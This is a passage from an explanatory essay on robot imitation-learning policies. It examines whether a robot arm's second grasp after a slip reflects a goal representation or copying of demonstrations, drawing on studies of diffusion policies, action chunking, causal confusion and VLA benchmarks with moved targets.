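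*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a revised version of the paper, keeps the hypothesis and says the table offers "reactivity without the need for action generalization". He and colleagues have since described such policies as retrieving memories reactively when data are sparse. The hypothesis was based on a small cup dataset. Extending it to a VLA trained on thousands of hours of recordings would require the star experiment to be a good guide to robots, and that experiment suggests that copying fades as data become denser.

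### From a slip to a second grasp

He and colleagues did not test slips, but their hypothesis clearly predicts how a policy would respond to one. Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper and lands upright a few centimetres to the left, and the gripper has opened again. The policy takes in a new image, and the closest stored moment now comes from another demonstration, in which the cup stood near its new position. The policy replays the approach from that demonstration, so the arm moves left, lowers the gripper and closes it.

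No recording contains the whole manoeuvre. The policy may have taken the first grasp from demonstration 12 and the second from demonstration 17, and in both demonstrations the operator succeeded at the first attempt. An onlooker would see a retry that no operator demonstrated, aimed at the cup's new position. So neither the novelty of the manoeuvre nor its accuracy rules out copying.

The same process can also make the arm miss repeatedly. If the cup lands between stored positions, the arm goes to one of the nearest, and the grasp succeeds only if the gripper is wide enough to cover the gap. If it isn't, the arm keeps missing in the same way, like the mat-unrolling policy of Chi and colleagues, unless a failed grasp happens to nudge the cup closer to a stored position.

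If the gripper remains closed after the miss, the policy's next movement is harder to predict. The cup on the table resembles the images from before a grasp, but the closed fingers resemble those from just before a lift. The movement depends on which similarity has more influence on the policy's output.

### Tasks that a simple table cannot do

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, grant that the lookup hypothesis may hold for simple tasks but argue that it cannot explain success on tasks that require precision. They tested a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool Hang, the simulated task in which Davies and colleagues observed a retry. The policy received exact object positions and blended the actions from the five most similar recorded states. Its best success rate was 12%, with actions predicted in chunks of 16, and it failed every run when it predicted one action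 at a time. Flow-matching policies averaged between 54% and 75%, depending on the network design.

This result is strong evidence against a simple table, but it does not rule out every table. Blending five movements can spoil a precise insertion that any one of them would have achieved, whereas He and colleagues' table replays a single movement. Their table also uses a learned measure of similarity, and in their test a cruder measure lowered success from 100% to 63.3%. The hypothesis would be better supported if someone built a table that could hang the tool.

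Pan and colleagues propose a different account, which they call manifold adherence. When a small error takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, the policy's output stays close to combinations of what the expert did in similar states. To measure this, they take the expert actions from the $k$ closest training states, write them as the columns of a matrix $A$ and calculate how far the policy's action $a$ is from the nearest weighted combination of them:

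$$\min_c \lVert a - Ac \rVert_2$$

A direct copy of one of these actions would score zero, and so would a new mixture of them. To create unfamiliar states that could really occur, Pan and colleagues disturbed the expert's actions slightly and let the simulator calculate the consequences. Flow-matching policies stayed closer to combinations of the expert's actions than policies trained by plain regression did. Pan and colleagues report that both kinds of policy fitted held-out demonstrations about equally well, and they cannot yet explain why the flow-matching policies stayed closer.

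The account suggests how a policy might cope with a displaced hook. If the policy's movements remain roughly expert-like in a new situation, they are more likely to lead back to a familiar one. Like a lookup table, such a policy doesn't need an internal target. The rule $5-0.5x$ isn't a table, and it also responds sensibly at positions that no demonstrator visited. If the lookup hypothesis fails for difficult tasks, that shows that policies generalise, but one would need other evidence that they represent outcomes.

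*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) uses the table as a starting point. It cites the finding that direct retrieval can compete with diffusion policies, and presents a controller that keeps its demonstrations at run time, retrieves movements from them, and adapts those movements instead of replaying them.

A policy's second grasp may differ from its first mainly because the scene has changed slightly, and less because the policy draws new random noise. Chi and colleagues reported that random starting noise could send their policy to either side of the T-shaped block. But in *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan and colleagues placed the arm on the block's axis of symmetry, sampled many action sequences from a flow policy and found that they all went to one side. Replacing the random noise with zeros left success at 97% in this task and lowered it only from 80% to 78% in Tool Hang.

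### Compounding errors and noisy demonstrations

A cloned policy that cannot return to familiar situations accumulates errors quickly. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately each time, it will make about one wrong move per run. If its first mistake makes every later move wrong too, it will make about 37 on average. As long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples this number. Roboticists call this compounding error. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from the engineer Dean Pomerleau, whose self-driving car drifted towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

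They split the policy's expected error into two parts. Let $J$ be the total difference between the policy's actions and the supervisor's along a path, $p_\pi$ the paths on which the policy takes the robot, and $p_*$ the paths on which the supervisor takes it:

$$E_{p_\pi}[J] = \underbrace{E_{p_\pi}[J]-E_{p_*}[J]}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{E_{p_*}[J]}_{\text{loss}}$$

Behaviour cloning minimises the second part. The first part, called covariate shift, arises because the policy's own actions lead to scenes the supervisor did not visit. Training on ordinary demonstrations does not directly reduce it.

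The method in *DART* reduces the shift by adding random noise to a person's commands while they demonstrate the task. The robot keeps straying slightly, and the person has to steer it back. The policy is trained to match the commands the person intended, without the noise. On the track, an expert who always starts at 0 never passes 10, so the recordings contain nothing about position 12. With noise, the hand sometimes lands there, and the expert moves it back by 1. A table with this entry would no longer leave the hand stuck at 12.

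The amount of noise affects how often the policy succeeds. Laskey and colleagues first train a policy on a few demonstrations, measure how far its commands differ from the supervisor's, and choose noise with a similar spread, which they can then scale up. In a physical experiment, a robot had to push clutter aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more for each method compared. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 49% of trials, and those trained on demonstrations with noise succeeded in 79%. With more noise, the success rate was 72%, perhaps because the robot was harder to steer.

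A trial counted as a success once the robot identified the bottle and cleared a path to it. A preplanned motion then grasped the bottle. The experiment therefore shows that noise helps a policy stay on course while pushing things aside, but it didn't test whether the policy would grasp again after a miss. Small disturbances of the hand would also seldom cause a drop, so the supervisor would seldom demonstrate picking up a dropped cup.

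Noise in the demonstrations teaches a policy to return to the demonstrated path. The policy is copying corrections, even though nobody set out to demonstrate mistakes. Human operators add some of this noise whenever their hands are unsteady. But the policy doesn't learn from noise why the path leads where it does. If the target on the track stays at 10 in every demonstration, recordings from 12 or 15 fit the same rule, $5-0.5x$, and the hand still goes to 10 when the target moves to 14. The policy withstands a wider range of disturbances but tracks the target no better.

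### Lifting because the gripper is closed

A policy may also respond to the wrong feature of a scene. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and does not respond to a pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on images without the dashboard has less information but drives better.

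Researchers call this causal confusion. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, say its typical symptoms are low loss on recorded data and poor performance once the policy is in control. De Haan and colleagues produced these symptoms in the game Pong by showing the player's previous action on the screen. The clone then predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving study in which a network given the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

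*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 experiments used simplified environments with a deliberately added misleading cue. It studies a more common case, in which a policy given past observations learns to repeat its previous action. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists such misleading cues among the drawbacks of long histories. Dropping the history does not remove the problem entirely, because the current scene also contains traces of past actions. For example, a closed gripper, like the brake light, indicates what the demonstrator has just done.

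Since flawless recordings never show a closed, empty gripper beside the cup, two rules fit them equally well.

| Gripper | Cup | In the recordings | Rule 1: lift if the gripper is closed | Rule 2: lift if the cup is in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | On the table | Approach and close | Approach and close | Approach and close |
| Closed | In the gripper | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Closed | On the table | Never occurs | Lift with nothing | Approach and close |

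Rule 1 produces the failed lift. It could also help explain why ACT on the SO-101 arm often carried on without an object, and why the BEHAVIOR entry's gripper stayed closed after a miss.

Rule 2 produces a retry, although no demonstrator ever made one. If each recorded action includes a gripper command, that command is "open" throughout an approach. When the cup is on the table, a policy that follows Rule 2 outputs the approach, including the command to open, so the empty gripper reopens and the arm tries again. This would explain how a scene that looks ready for a lift could lead to a second grasp instead. The policy has to register where the cup is, but it doesn't have to represent where the cup should end up.

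The demonstrations do not favour either rule, so which one the policy learns may depend on chance features of the data and the network. Closed fingers are an easy cue because the joint sensors report them as a single number, whereas the policy has to find the cup in an image. Training on several tasks could weaken that cue if the gripper is also closed and empty at other times, such as before a reach. This may be one reason Larchenko and colleagues saw an empty gripper reopen only after training on all 50 tasks.

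A misleading cue can also produce a retry by accident. Suppose every recording starts with the gripper fully closed, at a width of 0 centimetres. The gripper opens to 8 centimetres for the approach and stops at 6 when it closes around the cup. A policy that relies on this width will lift at 6 centimetres and open at 0. After a miss, the fingers meet and the width is 0, as at the start of a recording, so the policy opens the gripper and begins another approach. It would do the same if the cup had never been there, although the arm appears to have detected that the cup is missing.

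De Haan and colleagues argue that recordings alone cannot in general show which features cause an expert's actions. One has to set a feature deliberately and observe the response, for example by switching the brake light on by hand to see whether the expert brakes. Their method trains a single network to learn a policy for every possible selection of input features, then chooses among these policies by asking the expert about selected scenes or by measuring reward when the policies act. Choosing by reward uses information about success, which plain behaviour cloning never receives.

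An experimenter could apply the same idea to a trained arm by placing a foam block as wide as the cup between its fingers while the cup stands on the table. The arm should lift the block if the policy relies on the gap between its fingers, but drop the block and reach for the cup if the policy relies on the cup's position. Reaching for the cup would look far more purposeful, but Rule 2 also predicts it.

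## What action chunking does to retries

When a cup slips out of the gripper, the policy can respond only after it receives an image of the slip. Suppose the robot executes 10 actions a second, and 8 actions from each predicted chunk before it receives a new image. If the cup slips after the third action, five actions remain, and the arm continues for another 0.5 seconds as if it still held the cup. The delay ranges from almost zero, if the cup slips just before the next image, to nearly 0.8 seconds, if it slips just after one. An observer could easily mistake this variation for a difference in how well the policy detects the failure.

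Chunking may delay the start of a retry, but it may also make the arm more likely to finish it. A policy that predicts one action at a time has to predict again while the gripper is still half open. The camera image at that moment may resemble the middle of an ordinary grasp, so the gripper may close again. If a single chunk contains the opening, the move back above the cup and the start of the next approach, the arm carries out all three before the policy has to predict again.

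### From single actions to two-second chunks

ACT, the chunking policy that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts 100 sets of joint positions at a time, which cover two seconds of movement. They tested different chunk lengths in simulation on two tasks, passing a cube from one gripper to the other and inserting a peg into a socket, each with scripted and human demonstrations. They trained a separate policy for each length and switched off the averaging of overlapping predictions. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It dipped slightly at 200 and 400, where the arms carry out much of the task without a new camera image. Zhao and colleagues attribute the dip to slower reactions and the difficulty of predicting such long sequences.

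Part of the gain comes from making fewer separate predictions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Chunks also reduce idling, because a chunk longer than a demonstrator's pause includes the movement after it. Zhao and colleagues saw policies without chunking stop indefinitely in some situations.

Even with the dip, a policy that acted almost blindly did nearly as well as the best one, so these tasks seldom required a response to anything unexpected. The experiment therefore measures how well chunking keeps a robot out of trouble, not how well the robot recovers. Video clips show ACT reacting to some deliberate disturbances, but Zhao and colleagues ran no counted trials with them, so there is no recovery rate.

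Longer chunks also improved VINN, a lookup method that blends the actions recorded with the images most similar to the current one. VINN improved by replaying longer stretches of recorded movement, so a benefit from chunking is not evidence that a policy plans towards an outcome.

Averaging overlapping predictions raised ACT's best success rate by 3.3 percentage points, but it can delay a retry considerably. With chunks of 100, each moment has up to 100 predictions, and one second after a slip, half of them still date from before it. If the old predictions set the gripper to 0 centimetres (closed), the new ones set it to 8, and the two groups have equal weight, the robot receives a command for 4 centimetres, which neither group predicted.

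ACT also gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same observation, because it uses no random noise at run time. If its second grasp differs from its first, the scene, the arm's position or the predictions left over from earlier steps must have been different.

### Keeping to one plan or reacting sooner

Long chunks keep a movement coherent. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. If the policy replans every tenth of a second, the arm may switch between left and right until it hits the obstacle. If the arm carries out eight actions before the policy replans, it will probably be far enough to one side that the policy favours that side again. Such switching may be rarer than this example suggests, since the flow policy that Pan and colleagues tested always chose the same side of the T-shaped block from a symmetrical starting point.

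In *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in a simulation of the block-pushing task. They trained a diffusion policy on 200 human demonstrations with no disturbances to the block. During testing, they shifted the block by a fixed distance at every step, either always in the same direction or in a direction that changed every 50 steps. Each run lasted at most 300 steps, at 10 steps per second.

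| How the robot uses its predictions | No disturbance | Constant direction | Changing direction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executes 8 actions, then predicts again | 88.4% | 58.2% | 52.8% | 7 ms |
| Predicts again at every step | 84.6% | 76.1% | 61.6% | 54 ms |
| Predicts at every step and averages | 81.0% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 54 ms |
| Executes 8 actions, correcting each one | 92.5% | 77.6% | 71.9% | 7 ms |

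Under a constant shift, the 8-action version's score fell by 30 percentage points, while the score of the version that predicted at every step fell by fewer than 9. Without disturbance, the 8-action version did better by 4 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that constant replanning makes successive actions inconsistent. Averaging did worse than plain replanning in all three conditions, perhaps because old predictions slow the response without restoring a coherent plan. The test used 50 starting positions, and 50 single successes and failures can't produce a figure such as 88.4%, so the percentages must combine several runs or include partial credit. This makes the 4-point difference hard to judge, but the 18-point difference between the two versions under a constant shift is much larger.

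The last row of the table shows their own method. A diffusion policy predicts a chunk as usual, and an encoder compresses it into a short list of numbers. At every step, a second, much faster network takes in the most recent images, including the changes from one frame to the next, and a decoder combines its output with the compressed chunk to produce the next action. The method is "training-free" only in that the diffusion policy stays unchanged. Wu and colleagues trained the additional networks on the same undisturbed demonstrations, largely to reproduce the demonstrators' actions.

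The method therefore adds a second cloned component that reacts quickly, and neither component receives a new target. When Wu and colleagues removed the part that relates frame differences to the earlier images, success under the constant shift fell from 77.6% to 68.2%, while success without a disturbance stayed at about 93%. Much of the improved recovery seems to come from information about how the scene is moving. They also had a physical robot use the method to pick up a moving cup and to pour liquid into a moving cup, but they report no success rates.

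Bidirectional decoding, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an earlier attempt to keep a movement both coherent and reactive. According to Wu and colleagues, methods of this kind sample several action sequences in each prediction and select among them, which takes a lot of computing time. Whether the robot retries would depend on how the program selects. A rule that favours continuity with the previous chunk would keep the arm on one side of an obstacle, but just after the cup slips, it would also favour continuing the lift without the cup. The program can select a retry only if at least one of the sampled sequences contains one.

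### Diffusing a controller instead of a movement

A different design lets a robot go a long time between slow predictions and still respond to new observations. *Latent Weight Diffusion* (Hegde, Salhotra and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to generate the weights of a small neural network. That network controls the robot, receiving a new observation at every step, until the diffusion model generates a replacement. The robot therefore follows a rule for responding to what happens, rather than the fixed list of movements that an ordinary diffusion policy generates.

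They compared the two in the block-pushing simulation, varying the size of the disturbance and the time between diffusion predictions, which ranged from 16 to 128 steps. At each step, the T-shaped block had a 10% chance of jumping to a different position, so 16 steps would contain between one and two jumps on average, and 128 steps about 13. They ran every method ten times from each of 50 starting situations, for each of three training seeds.

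With 16 steps between predictions and little disturbance, the two methods performed similarly. With 128 steps, the generated controllers succeeded significantly more often at every level of disturbance. The same pattern appeared in two tasks that required an arm to lift an object or move a can, where the experimenters disturbed the gripper instead. Hegde and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary diffusion policies do better with short intervals and minimal disturbances.

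Two of their comparisons help explain the result. One method used the same kind of compressed code as theirs but decoded it into a list of movements, and it succeeded less often. This supports their view that the constant feedback, rather than the code, made the difference. They also trained an ordinary network, the same size as the generated controllers, directly on the demonstrations. It too received every observation, but it generally did worse than both diffusion methods. Frequent feedback is of limited use if the policy averages over demonstrators who pushed the block in different ways.

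### Feedback inside the chunk

Some newer designs combine a slow diffusion policy with a faster response to touch. A tactile sensor may register a slip before the camera image shows anything wrong. In the system of Xue, Ren and colleagues (2025), a diffusion policy predicts a compressed chunk at low frequency, and a decoder uses tactile feedback to adjust the movement at high frequency.

A different team, Xue, Rigo and colleagues (2026), in *Tube Diffusion Policy*, built the feedback into the diffusion policy itself. At the start of each chunk, their network removes noise from a single action instead of a whole sequence. At every later step it receives a new observation and predicts how the previous action should change. In training, the correct change is

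$$v = \frac{d\zeta}{dt} - \lambda\,(u - \zeta(t))$$

Here $\zeta(t)$ is the demonstrated command at time $t$, $u$ is a command with a little noise added, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The first term moves the command along the demonstration, and the second pulls a stray command back. The program adds noise only to the commands and pairs the noisy commands with observations from the original demonstrations. The training data therefore include no examples of what to do after someone moves an object. The network has to generalize from demonstrations in which the object was somewhere else.

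The paper's simplest example is a point that follows a demonstrated path along a line. Suppose the path runs from 0 to 10 centimetres and, halfway along, someone pushes the point back 3 centimetres. If the point executes the rest of a fixed chunk, it stops at 7 centimetres. With feedback at every step, it returns to the path and reaches 10.

Xue and colleagues also tested a physical robot hand that had to turn a box on a table and open a jar. The tube policy succeeded in 24 of 25 trials on each task, while an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded in 15 of 25 with the box and 21 of 25 with the jar. These trials didn't include deliberate disturbances. In separate demonstrations, the experimenters bent the robot's thumb or moved the jar during the task. The tube policy adapted, while the diffusion policy kept executing its chunk and got stuck when the thumb was bent. Xue and colleagues show these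 episodes as still images and don't give counts. The tube policy ran at over 100 steps per second and the diffusion policy at about 25, so part of the tube policy's advantage may come from faster computing.

Their simulations also show why frequent retries are a poor measure of persistence. In a version of the box-turning task, they took the noise-removal stage out of the tube policy and left only the stepwise changes. Success fell from 90% to 76%, and successful runs took an average of 61 steps instead of 40. Xue and colleagues explain that small errors accumulated, causing misses that often made several retries necessary. When the weakened policy had to grasp a bottle, a failed attempt usually made the bottle fall, so the robot could not retry in that run.

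### When a robot can afford not to look

Whether long chunks are safe depends partly on what happens to a small deviation while the robot acts without new observations. Suppose a hand slides along a groove whose sides push it back, so that any deviation from the demonstrated path halves at each step as long as the robot sends the demonstrated commands. If the hand never leaves the path in the recordings, the recordings don't determine how the policy responds to a deviation. The policy might then learn a wrong response that adds back 70% of the deviation at each step. If it replans at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of $0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$ per step and is nearly 1,500 times as large after 40 steps. This wrong response doesn't raise the training loss, because it has no effect when there is no deviation.

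If the policy instead predicts chunks of eight actions and the wrong response affects only the first, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 once and then halves seven times, which leaves less than 1% of it. If the wrong response affected all eight actions equally, the deviation would still grow, but by a factor of 1.4 over the chunk instead of 4.3 over eight separate predictions. So in a system that settles by itself, ignoring some observations can limit the effect of the robot's badly learned reactions.

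In an unstable system, the same chunk does harm. If a robot is balancing a stick and the deviation grows by 20% per step under the demonstrated commands, eight steps without feedback make it 4.3 times as large. The robot has to respond to the deviation, and it can learn the right response only if the recordings include deviations, which Laskey and colleagues ensured by adding noise to the demonstrators' commands. So chunking helps when deviations die out on their own, but when they have to be corrected, the robot needs exploratory data like this.

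Xue and colleagues prove a more general result for their tube policy. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the actual state and the demonstrated one. During a chunk, their assumptions give

$$\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert \le L_x \lVert e_t\rVert + L_u\,\varepsilon_a + \bar{w}$$

Here $L_x$ bounds how much of a deviation remains after one step under the same command, $L_u$ bounds the effect of a wrong command, $\varepsilon_a$ bounds how far the policy's commands differ from the demonstrator's, and $\bar{w}$ bounds the outside disturbance. A further assumption is that the diffusion step at the start of each chunk reduces the error to a fixed fraction of its size, plus a small remainder. If $L_x$ is below 1, the error stays within a fixed bound.

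The limit on the error comes mostly from the condition on $L_x$. With $L_x = 0.5$ and the last two terms adding up to 0.1 centimetres, the error would settle at or below 0.2 centimetres even without the diffusion step. But the condition does not hold for a dropped cup. If a cup lies 3 centimetres from its demonstrated position and the arm doesn't touch it, it is still 3 centimetres away at the next step, so $L_x$ is at least 1. The same is true of the T-shaped block and of the moving point in the paper's example. The theorem also assumes that the policy's commands stay close to the demonstrated ones, but an arm that has to fetch a cup from a new place needs different commands. The theorem explains how a robot can stay near a demonstrated path, which is a different problem from retrying after a slip.

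### A motor plan without an outcome

A chunk is a short motor plan, since it specifies the next two seconds of movement before the robot carries them out. People usually make plans in order to achieve something, so a defender of the goal-representation account could cite the chunk as evidence of a goal. But VINN produces the same kind of plan by copying recorded actions, so having a plan doesn't show that the policy used a represented outcome to select it.

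The code a policy uses to generate a long movement may also reflect something other than the outcome. Hegde and colleagues encoded 300 successful demonstrations of lifting an object, recorded by six people of varying skill. The codes clustered by operator, although training used no operator labels. This shows that a code for a complete movement can capture how someone performs it. It can't show whether the codes would also distinguish outcomes, because the outcome was the same in every demonstration.

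The robot's commitment to a chunk also isn't a commitment to a goal, because an engineer decides how many predicted actions the robot executes and can change that number without retraining. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the policy had the same parameters whether it executed eight actions or one, so its capacity to represent a goal, if any, was also the same. A difference in recovery between two robots with different chunk lengths is therefore weak evidence about their goals.

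Human performance also depends on timing. Zhao and colleagues asked six people to use a remote-controlled robot to thread a cable tie and separate two plastic cups. When the robot received new commands 5 times a second instead of 50, the tasks took 62% longer on average. The participants had the same goal at both rates, but their corrections reached the robot later at the slower one.

All three explanations of a retry predict that longer chunks will delay it, because each requires the policy to receive an image taken after the slip. An experiment that varies only the chunk length therefore measures when feedback starts to affect the robot's behaviour, but not how the policy uses it.

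Timing can still expose some false retries. If an experimenter records when the policy predicts each chunk, they can check whether the command to reopen the gripper came before the slip, in which case it cannot be a response to the slip. ACT's two-second chunks are long enough to contain an operator's whole fumble, in which the gripper closes, opens and closes again. To test for this, the experimenter could look at runs in which the first grasp succeeds. If the gripper still opens and lets go of the cup, the policy is replaying the fumble.

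## Experiments that move, remove or replace the target

After an ordinary slip, the cup is still within reach and still belongs on the shelf, so a second grasp is the right movement whether the policy represents that outcome, copies a demonstrator's correction or responds to a familiar image. An experimenter can start to separate these explanations by changing what the grasp would achieve while leaving most of the scene alone. If the cup is gone, a tin stands in its place, or the instruction now names another object, the familiar movement no longer leads to the requested outcome. Outcome devaluation in rats relies on the same principle, as does removing the egg while a goose is pulling it.

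We usually learn more when a robot fails such a test than when it passes. State feedback can explain why an arm follows a moved cup, but an arm that keeps going to the old place is not using the cup's current position to choose where to reach.

### The same path with the object gone

Most developers of VLAs report results on LIBERO, a suite of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy that had memorised one path per task would therefore score well.

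In one illustration of the problem, a robot arm was instructed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. The arm followed nearly the same path when the bottle was moved, removed or replaced with alphabet soup, and when the instruction was replaced with meaningless letters. It reached for the place where the missing bottle had stood, and it tried to pick up the soup. When the instruction was "xxx", it still put the dressing in the basket. Each case is a single illustration of an unnamed policy, without success rates.

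The reach for the missing object is the weakest of these observations, because Zhou and colleagues did not remove an irrelevant object for comparison. A strange image can trigger a default movement, as He and colleagues found, and a scene without its target may be strange enough to do so. This explains the soup result less well, because the soup is an ordinary LIBERO object. But with no dressing on the table, the policy had no correct object to choose, and no demonstrator had shown it how to decline a request.

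Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, giving each 50 attempts at each task. The task was still possible in every trial they counted. On the ten tasks of putting a grocery item in a basket, all three models succeeded in 98% or 99% of ordinary trials. When the experimenters moved the objects, OpenVLA failed every trial, π0 succeeded in about 2% and π0.5 in 17%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, with success rates of 90% to 98%, but when the experimenters asked for a different task, success fell to between 0% and 1%. A policy that ignored the instruction would show the same pattern.

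Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high ordinary scores come from rote memorisation. Success rates alone cannot establish this, because an arm may aim at the right object but fail to lift it.

### Where the gripper first closes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded which object was nearest the gripper when it first closed, to separate aim from skill. On LIBERO's Spatial suite with moved targets, SmolVLA first closed on the right object in 88.8% of trials but completed none of them.

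Their main comparison covers six VLAs on five of the grocery tasks. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another one in the scene and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene and requested a different object in it, one that stood in a different place than in its own demonstrations. The arm could then go to the requested object, to the place where demonstrators had always picked that object up, or to the pickup location for the scene's original task.

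| Policy | Target moved: closes on the target | Target moved: closes at its old place | New request: closes on the requested object | New request: closes at that object's old place | New request: closes at the scene's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 of 100 | 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 0 of 100 | 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 200 | 200 | 0 of 200 | 30 | 167 |
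| π0-FAST | 0 of 200 | 199 | 0 of 200 | 191 | 3 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 42 of 200 | 121 | 2 of 200 | 157 | 36 |

When the target swapped places with another object, five of the six policies closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 trials. Only the sixth, π0.5, ever closed it on the moved target. In 14 of π0.5's 42 successes, however, the swap had put the target where demonstrators had picked up other objects, so the arm might have been repeating a motion from training. These 14 successes came from the barbecue sauce and butter tasks, the two grocery tasks in which Zhou and colleagues had measured π0.5's highest success rates with moved objects (100% and 54%).

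The second test shows that policies can go to the old place for two reasons. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and mostly SmolVLA went wherever the scene's original task had taken place, so the new instruction hardly affected them. For π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, the instruction did change the destination, but it sent the arm to where the requested object, such as the butter, used to be. For these policies, the instruction works as a label for a demonstrated movement, which is one of the two possibilities raised earlier for "put the cup on the shelf".

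The severity of the collapse differs between studies. In Zhang and colleagues' runs of the benchmark, π0.5 completed 29.6% of trials with a changed request, averaged over three suites, while Zhou and colleagues had found that it completed almost none. The two groups may have used different versions of the benchmark or the policy. Their results for moved groceries were close, at 16.6% and 17%.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

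When an arm goes to the target's old position, the policy may be unable to find the target, or it may find the target and still send the arm elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out which was happening. A VLA divides its input into small units called tokens, such as image patches and pieces of words, and uses further tokens for the actions it predicts. Attention is the mechanism that lets one token take in information from others.

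After an object was moved, π0.5's attention from the words for the object to the image patches showing it was 6.4 times the average for the image. In the four other policies measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. So π0.5 appears to locate the moved object, but its arm usually goes to the old place.

Attention shows only where information could flow, so the next experiment blocked that flow. The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. Action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have already attended to it. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in 200 trials with moved targets. They excluded gripper closures at places where other objects had stood in training, which left 29 reaches for the unmodified policy.

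Blocking the route through the image reduced the 29 reaches to none, and blocking the direct route raised them to 64. With both blocked, there were 4. The policy was therefore already using the target's location to guide the arm, but the direct route usually overrode it. With the objects in their original places, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials when the direct route was blocked. In a similar run with the route through the image blocked, it reached the target in 213 of 250. Either route is usually enough in a familiar scene, so success there doesn't show which one controls the arm.

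To check what information the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens carries, they used a task with moved orange juice, hid the instruction from the image tokens, and gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object. All 50 of the gripper's first closes were at the second object's old location. When the action tokens received no instruction either, 30 were there.

The next step was to change the balance between the routes in a running policy. At each step of turning noise into a chunk, π0.5 predicts a direction of adjustment, the velocity $v$. The program calculates $v$ three times: normally, with the names of objects hidden from the main camera's image tokens, and with the whole instruction hidden from the action tokens. Subtracting the second and third results from the first gives the contributions of the two routes, $v_g$ for the image and $v_d$ for the direct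 route. The program then uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

Across all ten grocery tasks, this raised the share of 500 trials in which the gripper first closed on the moved target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. It required neither retraining the policy nor giving it the target's location. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the weights partly on the grocery tasks, but reaches also rose, from 18.2% to 42.5%, in trials whose tasks and starting states had not been used to choose them.

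The gains varied by object. π0.5 never reached the moved milk in 50 trials, but with the adjustment it did so in 46. The barbecue sauce showed no gain, and the attention measurements suggest that its name barely directs the model's attention to the bottle. Failures that look identical can therefore have different causes, and rote memorisation is too broad an explanation for π0.5's failures. The model could already locate most of these objects and reach for many of them in new places, although without the adjustment its arm usually went elsewhere.

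This is better evidence for a goal representation than any retry described so far, because it shows that the choice of action depends on an internal signal about the requested object. But that signal is about where to reach. All the grocery tasks end with an object in the same basket, so the experiment cannot show whether π0.5 also represents that outcome.

### Short distances and dropped cups

Success depends heavily on how far the target moves. Zhang and colleagues placed a bowl, some cream cheese and a wine bottle at new positions and left their old places empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the target in all 40 trials when the target had moved less than 20 centimetres, in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 centimetres, and in 24% beyond that. π0-FAST reached 80% of the targets moved the shortest distance, even though its attention does not reliably follow a moved object's name, but only 3%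 of those moved farthest. OpenVLA-OFT did badly at every distance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that camera feedback can refine a movement near the object without redirecting an arm that is heading elsewhere. In π0.5, the action tokens attend less to the target as the gripper gets farther from it, particularly in the wrist camera's image.

A dropped cup usually lands close to the gripper, so a retry falls within the range in which even π0-FAST often follows a displaced object. An arm that tracks a cup for five centimetres after a slip may still go to the wrong place if someone moves the cup to the other end of the table.

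### Stopping when the box looks right

The counting experiment in *LTM* kept the same kind of scene but changed how much of the task the robot had to do. The memoryless version of π0.5, described earlier, seemed to stop when a familiar number of objects remained in the box. The physical robot had learned from 50 demonstrations for each requested number, from one to four. A trial counted as a success only if the robot moved exactly the requested number of objects, returned to its starting pose and stayed still for ten seconds.

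| Requested number | Trials without memory | Average number moved without memory | Correct without memory | Correct with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.8 | 1 | 19 of 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 | 4 | 18 of 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 0 | 15 of 20 |

The robot's errors were mostly moving too many objects. Without memory, it did this in 48 of 60 trials, and the experimenters cut the last two conditions short because it kept picking for so long. It would have seemed very persistent to someone who did not know the instruction.

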